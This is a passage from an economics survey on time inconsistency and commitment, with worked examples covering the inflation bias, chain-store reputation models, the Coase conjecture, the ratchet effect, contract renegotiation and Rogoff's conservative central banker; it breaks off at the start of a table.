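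Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini replied that, in equilibrium, the model does not predict attempts to surprise the public. When people expect inflation of 2, the bank delivers 2 because anything less would cause a recession. In the table, stopping inflation suddenly raises the loss from 8 to 16. Officials in this position would talk about the pain of reducing inflation rather than about engineering a boom.

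This is a better answer to DeLong than to Blinder. If k is zero and people expect inflation of 2, the bank's best choice is 1. People would then expect less inflation, the bank would reduce it again, and it would gradually fall to zero. Fear of a recession can slow this decline but cannot keep inflation at 2 permanently.

Alex Cukierman gave a more direct answer in 2000. He showed that a bank that aims only for normal output can still produce too much inflation if it is uncertain about the economy and minds a recession more than a boom. Suppose output is equally likely to turn out 1 higher or 1 lower than the bank intended, and the bank gives the same weight as before to shortfalls but none to booms. With discretion, it will choose inflation of 0.5 to guard against a shortfall. People will expect this inflation, so it will not reduce the shortfall.

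Chappell and McGregor looked for evidence in the records of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings from 1970 to 1978, when Arthur Burns was chairman. In 1971 Burns opposed raising an interest rate while unemployment was high, partly because he expected Congress to react very negatively. In 1975 the president of the Boston branch told the committee that it could not defend a forecast of 5 percent growth to Congress or the public. Wanting faster growth in a slump is compatible with aiming only for normal output, but the pressure continued during the recovery. In January 1977, Burns was unwilling to slow money growth in case people thought he was frustrating the newly elected president. The records also show that officials treated the public's expectations as fixed at the time of each meeting, as the model assumes. Chappell and McGregor concede that they had to be selective and that this method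 cannot rigorously test one theory against another.

*Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation* (Ireland, 1998) tested a version of the model on American data from 1960 to 1997, with mixed results. In this version, the central bank's target for unemployment is a fixed fraction of the natural rate, so a higher natural rate means a larger gap and a stronger temptation to inflate. Inflation and unemployment should therefore drift up and down together over long periods, and the data supported this prediction. The model's ten restrictions on short-run movements failed badly, with a test statistic of 275 against a threshold of about 30 for rejection at the 0.1 percent level. The model implies that departures from the long-run relationship should be unpredictable from quarter to quarter, but in the data they persisted. Ireland replied that nobody should expect three simple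 equations to explain every movement in the data.

The long-run result is weaker support than it may seem, because the period contains only one long rise in inflation and one long fall. DeLong and John Taylor argued instead that policymakers in the 1960s believed they could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, and changed course after experience proved them wrong. If they are right, the cause of the inflation is gone, whereas if Ireland is right, inflation fell because the natural rate of unemployment did, and high inflation could return if bad luck raises that rate again. Doyle and Lam, in *Is the New Keynesian Explanation of the Great Dis Inflation Consistent*, observe that all the major competing theories broadly fit the American data, so economists often end up arguing about which is most plausible.

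Other countries' experience is hard to reconcile with the one-period model. Fischer noted that central banks in Germany, Japan and Switzerland had kept inflation low while retaining discretion. After the Napoleonic Wars, the American Civil War and the First World War, Britain and the United States even pushed prices down to restore their currencies' old value in gold. He concluded that the theory did not yet explain why the bias towards inflation was worse in some countries than in others, or how governments had suppressed it until the end of the First World War.

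## 1978–2004: Reputation in place of commitment

Central banks that keep inflation low without a binding rule may be protecting their reputations. A policymaker can have a selfish reason to keep a promise if breaking it would make people distrust the next one. Game theorists found this idea surprisingly hard to justify. Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (working paper 1974, revised and published 1978) describes a firm that seems to have every reason to build a reputation, although standard theory predicts that it will not try.

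### Twenty towns

A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs in each town are those of the one-shot entry game. If the competitor stays out, the store gets 5 and the competitor gets 1. If the competitor enters, each gets 2 if they share the market and 0 if they fight a price war.

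Backward induction begins in the last town. There is no later competitor to deter, so the store will share, and the 20th competitor enters. Nothing the store does in the 19th town can change this, so it shares there too, and the 19th competitor enters. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 competitors enter, the store never fights, and it earns 40.

Suppose the store instead fights any entry in the first 17 towns and shares in the last three. It earns 2 less from fighting than from sharing, but 3 more whenever a competitor stays out. Even if the first ten competitors enter and only the next seven stay out, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41.

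Selten found no error in the induction, but he thought deterrence was the better advice. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote him on what he would do in the store's position: "I would follow deterrence theory". He had the impression that most people shared this inclination, and that mathematically trained people accepted the logic of the induction but refused to act on it. He concluded that a theory of human behaviour has to allow for limited rationality. In his account, explicit reasoning is only one of several levels at which people make decisions, so a person can understand the rational solution and still do something else.

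It is also unclear what a competitor should think after seeing a move that the induction rules out. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, imagines that the first seven competitors trust the induction, enter, and meet seven price wars. The eighth may reasonably hesitate. If he and the next eight competitors stay out, the store's fights would have been a sensible investment, because it earns 45 in those nine towns alone, more than the 40 it could have earned by always sharing.

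Trockel tried to restore deterrence by letting the store choose its response in each town before learning whether the competitor has entered. He argued that this leaves the decision unchanged, because the response matters only if there is entry. But the store then cannot reconsider after entry, and Selten's analysis of the one-shot game had shown that this alone makes the threat credible.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, objected to the assumption that players are certain what others will do later. He asked people to choose between a fixed sum and relying on a sensible but anonymous stranger, who could either give them $1 million and herself $1 or leave both with nothing. Most would have accepted a fixed sum of less than $1 million. He argued that if the last competitor has even a slight doubt about whether the store will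 share, such doubts can grow from town to town as one reasons backward, until they deter most competitors. This argument requires a fight in one town to make the next competitor more doubtful, but Rosenthal did not derive that effect from the game.

### A small chance of a store that always fights

In 1982, two pairs of economists added the missing assumption, that the competitors are slightly unsure what kind of store they face. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) assumed a small probability that the store is "strong", meaning it gains from fighting even in the short run. A "weak" store has Selten's payoffs. In a companion article, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied richer models, including one in which the unusual store can only fight. The store's reputation is the probability that the competitors assign to its being strong.

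In the last town a weak store shares, so the competitor there enters if the reputation is below 1/2.

With two towns left and a reputation p below 1/2, a weak store must randomize between fighting and sharing. If it planned to fight for certain, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the store would give up 2 for no benefit. If it planned to share for certain, a fight would prove that it was strong and keep the last competitor out. That would be worth 3 to a weak store, so it would want to fight after all. It has to fight just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is p divided by the overall probability of a fight, so that probability must be 2p. The first of the two competitors stays out if 2p is more than 1/2, that is, if p is more than 1/4.

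At a reputation of 1/2, the last competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out, and he stays out with probability 2/3. Fighting in the previous town therefore gives a weak store an expected gain of 2/3 × 3 = 2 in the last town. This equals what the store loses by fighting, so it is willing to randomize.

With three towns left, a fight has to raise the reputation to 1/4, so the overall chance of a fight is 4p, and the competitor stays out if p is more than 1/8. In general, a reputation above (1/2)ⁿ deters entry with n towns left. This threshold halves with each additional town, so a reputation of 1/1000 deters entry until only nine towns remain.

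| Towns left | Reputation | What the competitor does | Chance of a fight if he enters | Reputation after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | 1/1000 | Stays out | 100% | 1/1000 |
| 10 | 1/1000 | Stays out | 51% | 1/512 |
| 9 | 1/1000 | Enters | 26% | 1/256 |
| 8, after one fight | 1/256 | Stays out with probability 2/3 | 50% | 1/128 |

If the store ever shares, everyone knows that it is weak, and all later competitors enter. If a competitor stays out, the others learn nothing about the store, so its reputation doesn't change. For example, if a competitor stays out when eight are left, the reputation is still 1/256, which is too low to deter the next competitor.

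In Selten's 20 towns, a weak store with this small initial reputation expects to earn 73, with 55 from the first 11 towns and 18 from the other nine. It would earn 40 if the competitors were certain it was weak. The store has made no commitment, but it would fight if someone entered the first town, because fighting would be its best choice at that point, given the competitors still to come. This requires the store to give later towns enough weight. With Selten's payoffs, a weak store that gives each town less than 2/5 of the weight of the one before shares at the first entry.

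### How much depends on the doubt

Subgame perfection is of little use in this model because the competitors cannot tell a strong store from a weak one, so the game has almost no subgames. Kreps and Wilson therefore used a stricter requirement, sequential equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, each player has beliefs at every information set, derived from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever possible, and the player's choices from there on are optimal given those beliefs.

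Some sequential equilibria are still odd. Suppose two towns remain and the store is strong with probability 2/3. In one sequential equilibrium, the first competitor enters and even a strong store shares the market, because the second competitor would take a fight as evidence of weakness. Kreps and Wilson excluded such equilibria by assuming that a fight never lowers the store's reputation. The path of play is then unique, except at a few exact values of the initial reputation.

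Milgrom pointed out that deterrence can work even when every competitor knows that the store is weak but is unsure whether the others know it. The store may then fight to appear strong to competitors who already know it is weak. Selten's induction requires common knowledge, which few real markets have. Everyone must know that the store is weak, everyone must know that everyone knows, and so on.

The result is less robust when the rival also has a reputation to build. Kreps and Wilson considered a single rival with many chances to enter, who may be "strong", meaning that it gains from entering even if the store fights. Each side then fights, hoping that the other will give in first. In their continuous-time version, with Selten's payoffs, a store thought to have a 1/1000 chance of being strong gains nothing from that reputation if the chance that the rival is strong is 1/100 or more.

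More seriously, different small doubts would give different results. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any behaviour by choosing the right doubt, and wrote that nothing in game theory would help with the choice. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a result of this kind in 1986. Reputation can explain why a store fights, but only if we assume something about what its competitors consider possible.

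### A bound for patient players

In 1989 Fudenberg and David Levine proved a result that depends much less on the details of the opponents' doubt. In their model, a long-lived player meets an endless series of opponents. Each opponent plays once, cares only about that encounter, and sees what the long-lived player did in the past. The opponents give some positive probability, however small, to a type that always takes the action the long-lived player would most like to commit to. If she is sufficiently patient, she earns nearly her Stackelberg payoff, or more, in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types the opponents consider possible.

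The proof bounds the number of times the opponents can be surprised. In the chain-store game, a competitor enters only if he thinks the chance of a fight is at most 1/2. If the store then fights, its reputation at least doubles. A reputation that starts at 1/1000 therefore reaches at least 512/1000 after nine fights, and no competitor will enter after that. So in any equilibrium, a store that always fights has at most nine fights.

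In the worst case, the nine fights come first. If the store gives each town 99 percent of the weight of the one before, its average payoff per town is at least 0.99⁹ × 5, or about 4.6, compared with 2 if it always shared and 5 if it could commit to fighting. As the store becomes more patient, the nine fights matter less and the bound approaches 5.

The bound is informative because an endless game has many equilibria when everyone knows that the store is weak. In one, the store deters all entry, and in another, everyone enters and the store always shares. A small doubt about the store's weakness eliminates the second equilibrium if the store is patient. But the argument holds only if opponents consider just their own encounter. A patient opponent might accept a loss now to influence later play, so she might not choose her best reply to the action she expects today. The 1989 result also covers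 only commitments to a definite action. Fudenberg and Levine extended it to random actions in 1992.

### Reputations that wear away

The competitors can see whether the store fought, but customers often can't be sure whether a firm was careful, because even a careful firm can have bad luck. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that this kind of imperfect monitoring makes such reputations temporary.

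Suppose careful work gives a good product 90 percent of the time and careless work 70 percent, and customers see only the product. They think a firm may be a type that is always careful. An ordinary firm saves money by being careless, but it can imitate the careful type to win customers.

If the ordinary firm imitated the careful firm forever and customers expected this, they would learn nothing about the firm's type from a bad product. They would therefore ignore it, and the firm could be careless without harming its reputation. Customers must therefore expect some carelessness. But if an ordinary firm is sometimes careless, its record will eventually look different from a careful firm's.

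A strong reputation also weakens the incentive to protect it. If customers are 99 percent sure that a firm is the careful type, and think an ordinary firm would be careless, one bad product lowers their confidence only to about 97 percent.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that if the player is ordinary, the opponents' belief in the committed type falls to zero in the long run with probability 1. Their theorem requires that any signal can occur after any action, that enough signals will reveal which actions the player is taking, and that the committed behaviour is not what an ordinary player would choose in a single encounter. The result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 paper, which allowed for imperfect monitoring. A patient firm can expect nearly its Stackelberg payoff when it starts, because the good years come first and it discounts the later ones, when it may have no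 reputation left.

News from other sources can have a similar effect. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2025) returned to a chain store with a fixed number of towns, but added some public news about the store's type after each town, even if nobody had entered. A longer game makes a reputation more valuable but also gives competitors more time to learn the store's type. They found that if fighting is cheap enough, any initial reputation, however small, deters the early competitors in a sufficiently long game. Above a certain cost of fighting, a store with a low enough reputation faces entry from the start, however many towns there are.

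### A central bank's reputation

In 1983, Barro and Gordon applied reputation to monetary policy in a model where the public knows the central bank's type. People trust the bank's promise of low inflation as long as it keeps its word. If it breaks the promise, they punish it by expecting the discretionary rate of inflation for the next period, and then trust it again. Economists call this a trigger strategy because a violation triggers the punishment.

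With the numbers used earlier for the inflation model, the bank's loss is 4 if it keeps a promise of zero inflation, 2 if it breaks the promise by surprise, and 8 if people expect discretion. Breaking the promise lowers the bank's loss by 2 now but raises it by 4 in the next period. The bank therefore keeps its promise if 4β ≥ 2, or β ≥ 1/2, where β is the weight it gives to the next period.

A less patient bank can still sustain a weaker promise. If it promises inflation of π*, breaking its word saves (2 − π*)²/2 now and costs 4 − π*² in the next period. The lowest promise it will keep is

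π* = (2 − 4β) / (1 + 2β)

For β = 0.3 this is 0.5, well below the discretionary rate of 2. In Barro and Gordon's main example, each extra unit of surprise inflation brings the same benefit as the last. A promise of zero inflation then fails whenever the bank discounts the future at all, and the best inflation rate the bank can sustain lies between zero and the discretionary rate.

With a trigger strategy, low inflation can be an equilibrium without a binding rule, but it need not be the outcome, because inflation of 2 in every period is also an equilibrium. The length of the punishment is arbitrary, and millions of people would have to settle on the same one. Low inflation also stops being an equilibrium if the bank has a known last period. The bank will inflate in that period whatever it has done before, so it has no reputation to protect in the period before and will inflate then too. The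 same reasoning applies to every earlier period, as it does for the chain store.

David Backus and John Driffill avoided the last problem in 1985 by applying Kreps and Wilson's method. In their model, the public is unsure whether the government is "hard-nosed" and will never inflate, or has the preferences that Barro and Gordon assumed. Early in a long enough term, the second kind of government also keeps inflation at zero. Later it randomizes between zero inflation and inflating, and in the last period it inflates.

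The public's doubts hurt even a government that is determined to keep inflation at zero. Suppose people think there is a one-in-four chance that inflation will be 2, and otherwise expect zero. They set wages for average inflation of 0.5. If inflation is then zero, output falls 0.5 below normal. Without a binding and credible rule, a government that intends to keep its promise may therefore have to go through a recession before people believe it.

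### Reputation in the laboratory

Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested the theory in 1988 with a lending game. One subject played a borrower who faced a different lender in each of eight rounds, and each lender saw the borrower's earlier choices. A lender received 10 for refusing a loan, 40 if the borrower repaid, and −100 if the borrower defaulted. An ordinary borrower earned 150 by defaulting and 60 by repaying. With probability 1/3, the experimenters instead gave the borrower payoffs that made repaying better. The lenders knew this probability but not which payoffs the borrower had.

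With these payoffs, a lender should make a loan only if the chance of repayment is at least 79 percent. The same calculation as for the chain store implies that even an ordinary borrower should always repay in the first three rounds and begin to default at random in the fourth. Lenders should start refusing some loans in the fifth.

Once the subjects had played many of these eight-round sequences, their behaviour broadly followed this pattern. Ordinary borrowers usually repaid early and defaulted more often towards the end, while lenders became more cautious. But there was more trust than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain much of the difference by assuming that lenders expected about 17 percent of ordinary borrowers to behave honestly anyway. They called this belief a "homemade" prior because the subjects brought it with them to the experiment.

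Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin tested the chain-store game itself in 1994. Subjects playing the incumbent faced a series of entrants, and some incumbents had payoffs that made fighting their best short-run response. Earlier experiments by Mark Isaac and Vernon Smith, in a differently designed market, had found no predatory pricing, but Jung, Kagel and Levin saw it regularly. Weak incumbents, for whom fighting was not the best short-run response, fought early entrants and more often gave way to late ones. This pattern became clearer as subjects gained experience. But entrants did not follow the equilibrium closely, and some entered in early rounds when the theory predicted that nobody would.

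Both experiments support Selten's hunch that people will accept a loss to deter or reassure those who come later, but they are weaker evidence for the exact calculations behind the equilibrium. A homemade prior makes the theory more realistic, since people do doubt one another's motives without being told to, but it also lets the theorist adjust the prior after seeing the results.

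## 1981–2026: Contracts and prices that can be revised

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase conjectured that a monopolist could lose her market power if she sells a durable good, which each customer needs to buy only once. After the keenest customers have paid the monopoly price, she gains by cutting it for the rest, and customers who foresee the cut wait for it. Coase argued that if she can change her price quickly enough, she has to set her first price close to her cost, as though she had many competitors. Nancy Stokey and Jeremy Bulow worked out formal versions of the argument in 1981 and 1982.

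### Competing with one's own later prices

Suppose buyers' values for a good are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to make. The seller sets a price at each of two dates, and everyone discounts second-date payoffs by half. If she can commit to a price of 0.5 at both dates, half of the buyers buy at the first date and she earns 0.25 per potential buyer, the most she can get.

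That plan is not time consistent. At the second date, only buyers with values below 0.5 are left, and she would rather charge them 0.25.

Without commitment, her best plan has to be found by working backward. If the buyers left at the second date have values below v, she charges v/2, sells to half of them and earns v²/4. A buyer with value v must therefore be indifferent between paying the first price, p₁, and waiting:

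v − p₁ = ½(v − v/2)

This gives p₁ = ¾v, so her total profit is

¾v(1 − v) + ½ × v²/4

which is largest at v = 0.6. She charges 0.45 and then 0.30.

| Case | First price | Second price | Share buying at the first date | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of 0.50, kept | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 |
| Promise of 0.50, believed and broken | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.281 |
| No commitment, opening at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 33% | 0.222 |
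| No commitment, best opening price | 0.45 | 0.30 | 40% | 0.225 |

She loses only a tenth of her profit here, because she has a single chance to cut the price and waiting halves buyers' gains. When prices can change more often, buyers lose less by waiting. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, describe an equilibrium from Stokey's work for the same buyers when there is no last date. The opening price is s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − δ) and δ is the weight of a payoff one date later. Profit is half the opening price. For δ = 0.5 the seller opens at 0.41 and earns 0.21. For δ = 0.99 she opens at 0.09 and earns 0.045, and for δ = 0.9999 she earns only 0.005.

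A final selling date helps the seller a little, because she cannot cut the price after it. With 200 dates and δ = 0.99, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates an opening price of 0.115 and a profit of 0.058, still less than a quarter of what she would earn if she could commit to her prices.

### When the conjecture holds

Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1986) proved that as the time between offers shrinks, the opening price falls to the seller's cost or the lowest value any buyer places on the good, whichever is higher. Their theorem requires buyers' strategies to be stationary, meaning that whether a buyer accepts a price lower than all earlier ones doesn't depend on what those earlier prices were.

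How restrictive this is depends on the buyers with the lowest values. Gul and colleagues showed that if even these buyers value the good at more than it costs, then, apart from exceptional cases and under a mild technical condition, there is only one equilibrium path, and it is stationary. The seller lowers the price in a finite number of steps until everyone has bought. If values run down to cost, some buyers always remain, so the market never closes, and many equilibria exist.

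Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, showed that when offers are frequent, subgame perfect equilibria can give the seller any profit between zero and the full monopoly profit. In the profitable equilibria, she lowers her price very slowly, and buyers expect her to continue. If she cuts it faster, they expect Coase's outcome from then on, which would leave her almost no profit. This is a trigger strategy like the one that keeps Barro and Gordon's central bank to its promise. Like the chain store's threats, it fails if sales must end at a known stage.

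The theorem also assumes so many buyers that nobody notices whether any one of them has bought. Suppose instead that there are two buyers, who value the good at 3 and 1. A patient seller can charge 3 until the buyer who values it at 3 has bought, and then charge 1. That buyer gains nothing by waiting, because the price will not fall until he buys. EconPort, an economics teaching site, describes a similar model in which a seller facing finitely many buyers can earn more than the usual monopoly profit.

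### More goods and richer menus

Recent work has found that what the seller can offer at one time may matter as much as how often she can change the offer. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies a seller with many goods and one buyer, whose value for each good is independently either low or high.

Suppose each good is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to the buyer. If the seller negotiates over each good separately and δ is close to 1, she gets about 1 per good. The buyer expects to be able to pay 1 at the next date, so with δ = 0.99 he will pay at most 1.02 now for a good worth 3, and 1 for a good worth 1. With thousands of goods, the most he will pay almost certainly averages very close to 1.01 per good, so he will almost certainly accept an offer of all the goods together at slightly less than 1.01 each. The seller earns more this way than by selling the goods separately,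 so separate sales cannot be an equilibrium. Whitmeyer proved that if the number of goods grows fast enough relative to the parties' patience, the seller's revenue per good rises to the average value, which is 2 in this example. She could get only 1.5 per good by committing to a fixed price for each.

But if she can revise her offers often enough, the result reverses and her revenue per good falls back to the low value of 1. The number of revisions needed may grow exponentially with the number of goods, so the theorem leaves open a wide range of cases between the two limits.

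In *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment*, Li (2025) found that a menu can also replace commitment. A broker sells data about consumers to a producer whose costs are private. If the broker can offer several datasets at different prices, a low-cost producer buys a large one, a high-cost producer buys a small one, and everyone buys immediately. Nobody is left to receive a better offer later, so the broker earns as much as he would with full commitment, however patient the parties are. If he can offer only one dataset and price at a time, patient parties can end up with many different divisions of the gains, even though every producer values the data at more than it costs to provide, which usually leads to Coase's outcome. Datasets that are equally good for a high-cost producer can differ in value to a low-cost one, so the broker can reward or punish earlier behaviour through the dataset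 he is expected to offer next.

### The ratchet effect

Coase also pointed out that the seller could more simply lease the good. Customers who value it highly then stay in the market, so the seller has no reason to lower the rent.

Leasing works less well if the seller recognises her customers. A customer who pays a high rent this year reveals that he could pay it again next year, so he may refuse it to avoid being charged as much again. *Conditional Recall (2025)* suggests that the seller could restore her monopoly power if she could credibly commit to forgetting who her buyers were.

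Workers have long behaved like these tenants, a pattern economists call the ratchet effect. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) quotes two organisational psychologists on workers' belief, "not without some factual basis", that management will not keep paying high piece rates to people who earn well above the standard. Managers of Soviet-type firms similarly held back output because a good year would bring a higher target.

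Earlier models of the ratchet effect assumed that the planner committed to a rule for revising targets. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) dropped that assumption. In its model, the planner chooses a bonus scheme, sees what the firm produces, and uses that information to choose the best scheme for the second period. The firm may hide or reveal whether its productivity is high or low. Even when the firm reveals it, the planner may have had to offer a first-period scheme that would be a poor choice if there were only one period. Freixas and colleagues found that the planner should generally expect to pay a higher bonus per unit in the first period than it would if there were no second.

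Laffont and Tirole's model shows why full revelation can become impossible. Suppose a regulator hires a firm to build one road a year for two years. Without special effort a road costs 10, but only the firm's manager knows this. He can lower the cost to 10 − e through effort e, which he dislikes as much as a loss of e²/2. The regulator reimburses the cost and pays a fee on top. In the first year, the fee falls by 1 for every 1 the road costs.

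If the manager thinks only about the first year, he chooses an effort of 1, and the road costs 9. The regulator can then work out that the road would have cost 10 without effort. Next year the regulator will demand a cost of 9 again and pay a fee of 0.5, which only just compensates the manager for his effort.

Now suppose he makes an effort of 0.9 in the first year, so the road costs 9.1. His fee falls by 0.1, but his effort costs him 0.095 less, so he loses only 0.005. The regulator concludes that his roads cost 10.1 without effort, and the next year it demands a cost of 9.1 for the same fee of 0.5. Meeting that demand takes an effort of 0.9, which costs him 0.405 and leaves him 0.095 better off. He gains overall unless he gives the second year less than about a twentieth of the weight of the first. With a smaller deception, the first-year loss shrinks much faster than the second-year gain,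 so some deception always leaves him better off.

The regulator could try to prevent this with a larger first-year reward for low costs. But a slightly less efficient firm could then imitate a more efficient one, collect the reward, and quit before facing the tougher target. Laffont and Tirole proved that if firms' efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-year scheme will get every firm to reveal how efficient it is, so firms of different efficiency must sometimes produce at the same cost.

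If a regulator can commit, the best plan it can make in advance is to offer the same scheme in both years and ignore in the second what it learned in the first. Laffont and Tirole thought such a commitment was often unrealistic, because one administration cannot bind the next and nobody can describe in advance the new tasks and technologies a contract would have to cover.

A longer relationship does not always help the two sides learn about each other. Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* studies a firm and a worker who may stay together indefinitely. When both are very patient, a firm that thinks the worker is probably unproductive offers everyone the same contract and never learns more, while a firm that thinks the worker is probably productive gets rid of unproductive workers at the start.

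### Contracts that both sides want to change

An ordinary enforceable long-term contract is only a partial remedy for time inconsistency. It prevents either party from changing the terms alone, but the two can still agree to change them. A court enforces a contract when one side complains, and neither side complains about a change that both want.

For some purposes this is enough. For example, an agreement to share a random gain still holds after the draw, because the person who lost the draw will refuse to cancel it.

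Contracts that reward effort are more fragile. Suppose a worker's utility is the square root of her pay, minus 1 if she works hard, and she could get a utility of 4.5 elsewhere. Hard work raises the chance that a project succeeds from 1/4 to 3/4. Success is worth 100 to her employer, who can see the result but not the effort. The cheapest contract that makes her willing to work hard pays 36 for success and 16 for failure. Her expected utility from working hard is then ¾(6) + ¼(4) − 1 = 4.5, the same as if she didn't. On average, the employer pays her 31 and makes a profit of 44.

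Once she has worked hard, but before anyone knows the result, the variable pay only exposes her to risk. She would accept a fixed 30.25, whose square root is 5.5, in place of pay that averages 31. Both sides therefore gain if they replace the variable pay with any fixed amount between 30.25 and 31. But if she expects this, she will not work hard, because she would get the fixed pay anyway.

In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (1990), Fudenberg and Tirole proved that if the employer can offer to renegotiate after the worker has chosen her effort, no contract can ensure that she always works hard. In equilibrium, she randomizes between high and low effort. The best contract lets her choose among pay schemes after she has chosen her effort, with safe schemes for workers who chose low effort.

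In the example, the contract could let her choose between fixed pay of 20.25 and the original variable pay of 36 or 16. If she has not worked hard, the two are equally good for her, and she takes the fixed pay. If she has worked hard, she prefers the variable pay. The employer would then like to insure her by narrowing the gap between 36 and 16. But this would make the variable pay more attractive to her if she had not worked hard, so he would have to raise the fixed pay as well. The change benefits him only if he thinks the chance that she worked hard is above 6/7. If she works hard with probability 6/7, he does not change the contract. His average profit is then about 38.4, compared with 44 if neither side could reopen the contract.

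The result depends on who proposes the change. Wickelgren (2003) notes in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* that later work by Ching-to Albert Ma and Steven Matthews reached the opposite conclusion for cases where the worker makes the offer. An employer asked for fixed pay has reason to suspect that the worker has been idle, and can refuse.

Renegotiation also undermines contracts meant to ensure honest reporting. In 1989, Mathias Dewatripont studied labour contracts in which only the firm knows how well it is doing. A contract can deter the firm from falsely claiming hard times to pay less by requiring it to cut more jobs than it otherwise would whenever it makes that claim. But after an honest report of hard times, the firm and its workers would both rather keep some of those jobs. If everyone expects them to agree to do so, the requirement no longer deters a false report.

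The same problem brings back the Coase conjecture. A seller might sign a contract with a buyer that rules out any later discount, but if the buyer then declines to buy at the high price, both will want to cancel that clause. In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Hart and Tirole (1987) found that if the two can renegotiate, their best long-term contract is closely related to the outcome of Coase's market without commitment. A contract with an outsider who would lose if the clause were cancelled may do better, although Schelling had already noted that the outsider may sell his consent. Secretly renegotiating a delegate's instructions creates a related difficulty.

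### Why people stop reporting honestly

The revelation principle let Holmstrom and Myerson limit their search for good decision rules to those that make people report their types honestly. Whatever a person would do under some complicated set of rules, a designer can offer to do for her once she reports her type. If she reports honestly, she gets the same outcome as before, so she has no reason to lie.

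The argument assumes that the designer will not use the report for anything else. But a designer who can commit only to today's rules will use it again tomorrow, as the regulator does with the cost of the first road.

Suppose a company leases machines to 100 customers for two years. A machine is worth 3 a year to 80 of them and 1 a year to the other 20, and everyone gives the second year half the weight of the first. If the company could commit to a rent of 3 in both years, it would earn 360. However, it cannot commit to the second year's rent, and it recognises its customers from one year to the next.

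If customers reveal their values in the first year, the company will charge each one that value in the second. A high-value customer can avoid this by turning down the machine in the first year and renting it for 1 in the second. This saves her 2, which counts as 1. To get her to reveal her value, the company has to lower the first-year rent to 2. It then earns 280 from the high-value customers and 10 from the others, or 290 in total.

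The company can do better if it learns less. If it charges 3 in the first year and each high-value customer accepts with probability 7/8, then on average 70 of them accept, while 10 refuse along with the 20 low-value customers. In the second year, the company can collect 30 from these 30 customers by charging either 1, which all of them will pay, or 3, which only the 10 high-value customers will pay. It is therefore willing to charge 3, so high-value customers gain nothing by refusing in the first year and are willing to accept without a discount. The company earns 315 from the 70 who accept and 15 from the rest, for a total of 330.

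Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, proved in general that a designer dealing with one privately informed person can still ask for her type, and that honesty can still be one of her best choices. But she may have to lie some of the time, like the ten customers who behave as though the machine were worth only 1 to them. Bester and Strausz also indicated that this result does not extend to several people with private information.

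In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018; journal publication 2022), Doval and Skreta restored honest reporting by having the customer report to a device instead of to the designer. The device carries out today's transaction and passes on only part of the report to the designer. For the leasing company, the device would receive every customer's true value, let each high-value customer rent with probability 7/8, and turn away everyone else. The company would know that every renter had a high value and that each customer turned away had a one-in-three chance of having one. It would earn the same 330, with every customer reporting truthfully.

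Doval and Skreta proved that such devices can reproduce every equilibrium outcome, and that the designer needs no messages from them except beliefs about the person's type. These beliefs must average to the prior, as in the prosecutor example. Here the company is certain about 70 customers in 100 and puts the chance at 1/3 for the other 30, which averages to 80 percent. Whatever the designer does later must also be the best choice given those beliefs, a condition that a designer with full commitment could ignore. Doval and Skreta applied this method to a durable good sold over two dates and found that a seller can sometimes earn more by rationing the good at the first date than by posting a price.

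In all of these models, the seller's preferences stay the same, but her beliefs change as she learns more, so she wants a different price. Doval and Skreta (2019), in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, showed that solving her problem is formally equivalent to solving a game among the successive selves of one person with inconsistent plans.

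## 1985–2007: Delegation to someone with different preferences

A seller who cannot commit to keeping her price up could delegate pricing to someone who dislikes discounts and so needs no contract forbidding them. Schelling mentioned the idea in his 1956 essay, noting that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a minor car accident more convincingly than a driver can, because the company also has to consider future accidents. From 1985, economists worked out how far such a delegate's preferences should differ from those of the person who appoints him.

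### Rogoff's conservative banker

A country could try to prevent inflation by writing a monetary rule into its constitution. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff objected that nobody can foresee every shock the rule would have to allow for, and that a vaguely worded exception invites abuse. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), he had proposed appointing a central banker who puts more weight on inflation relative to employment than society does.

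To see what this costs, add a shock u to the inflation model, so that the output gap is

y = π − πᵉ + u

The shock is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The banker sees it before choosing inflation, but firms and workers have to agree on wages before it arrives. Society's loss is still π² + (y − 2)², while the banker minimises π² + b(y − 2)². He chooses

π = 2b − bu/(1 + b)

and the output gap is u/(1 + b). A lower b reduces average inflation, which is 2b, but output then absorbs more of each shock.

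| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Inflation after a bad shock | Output gap after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
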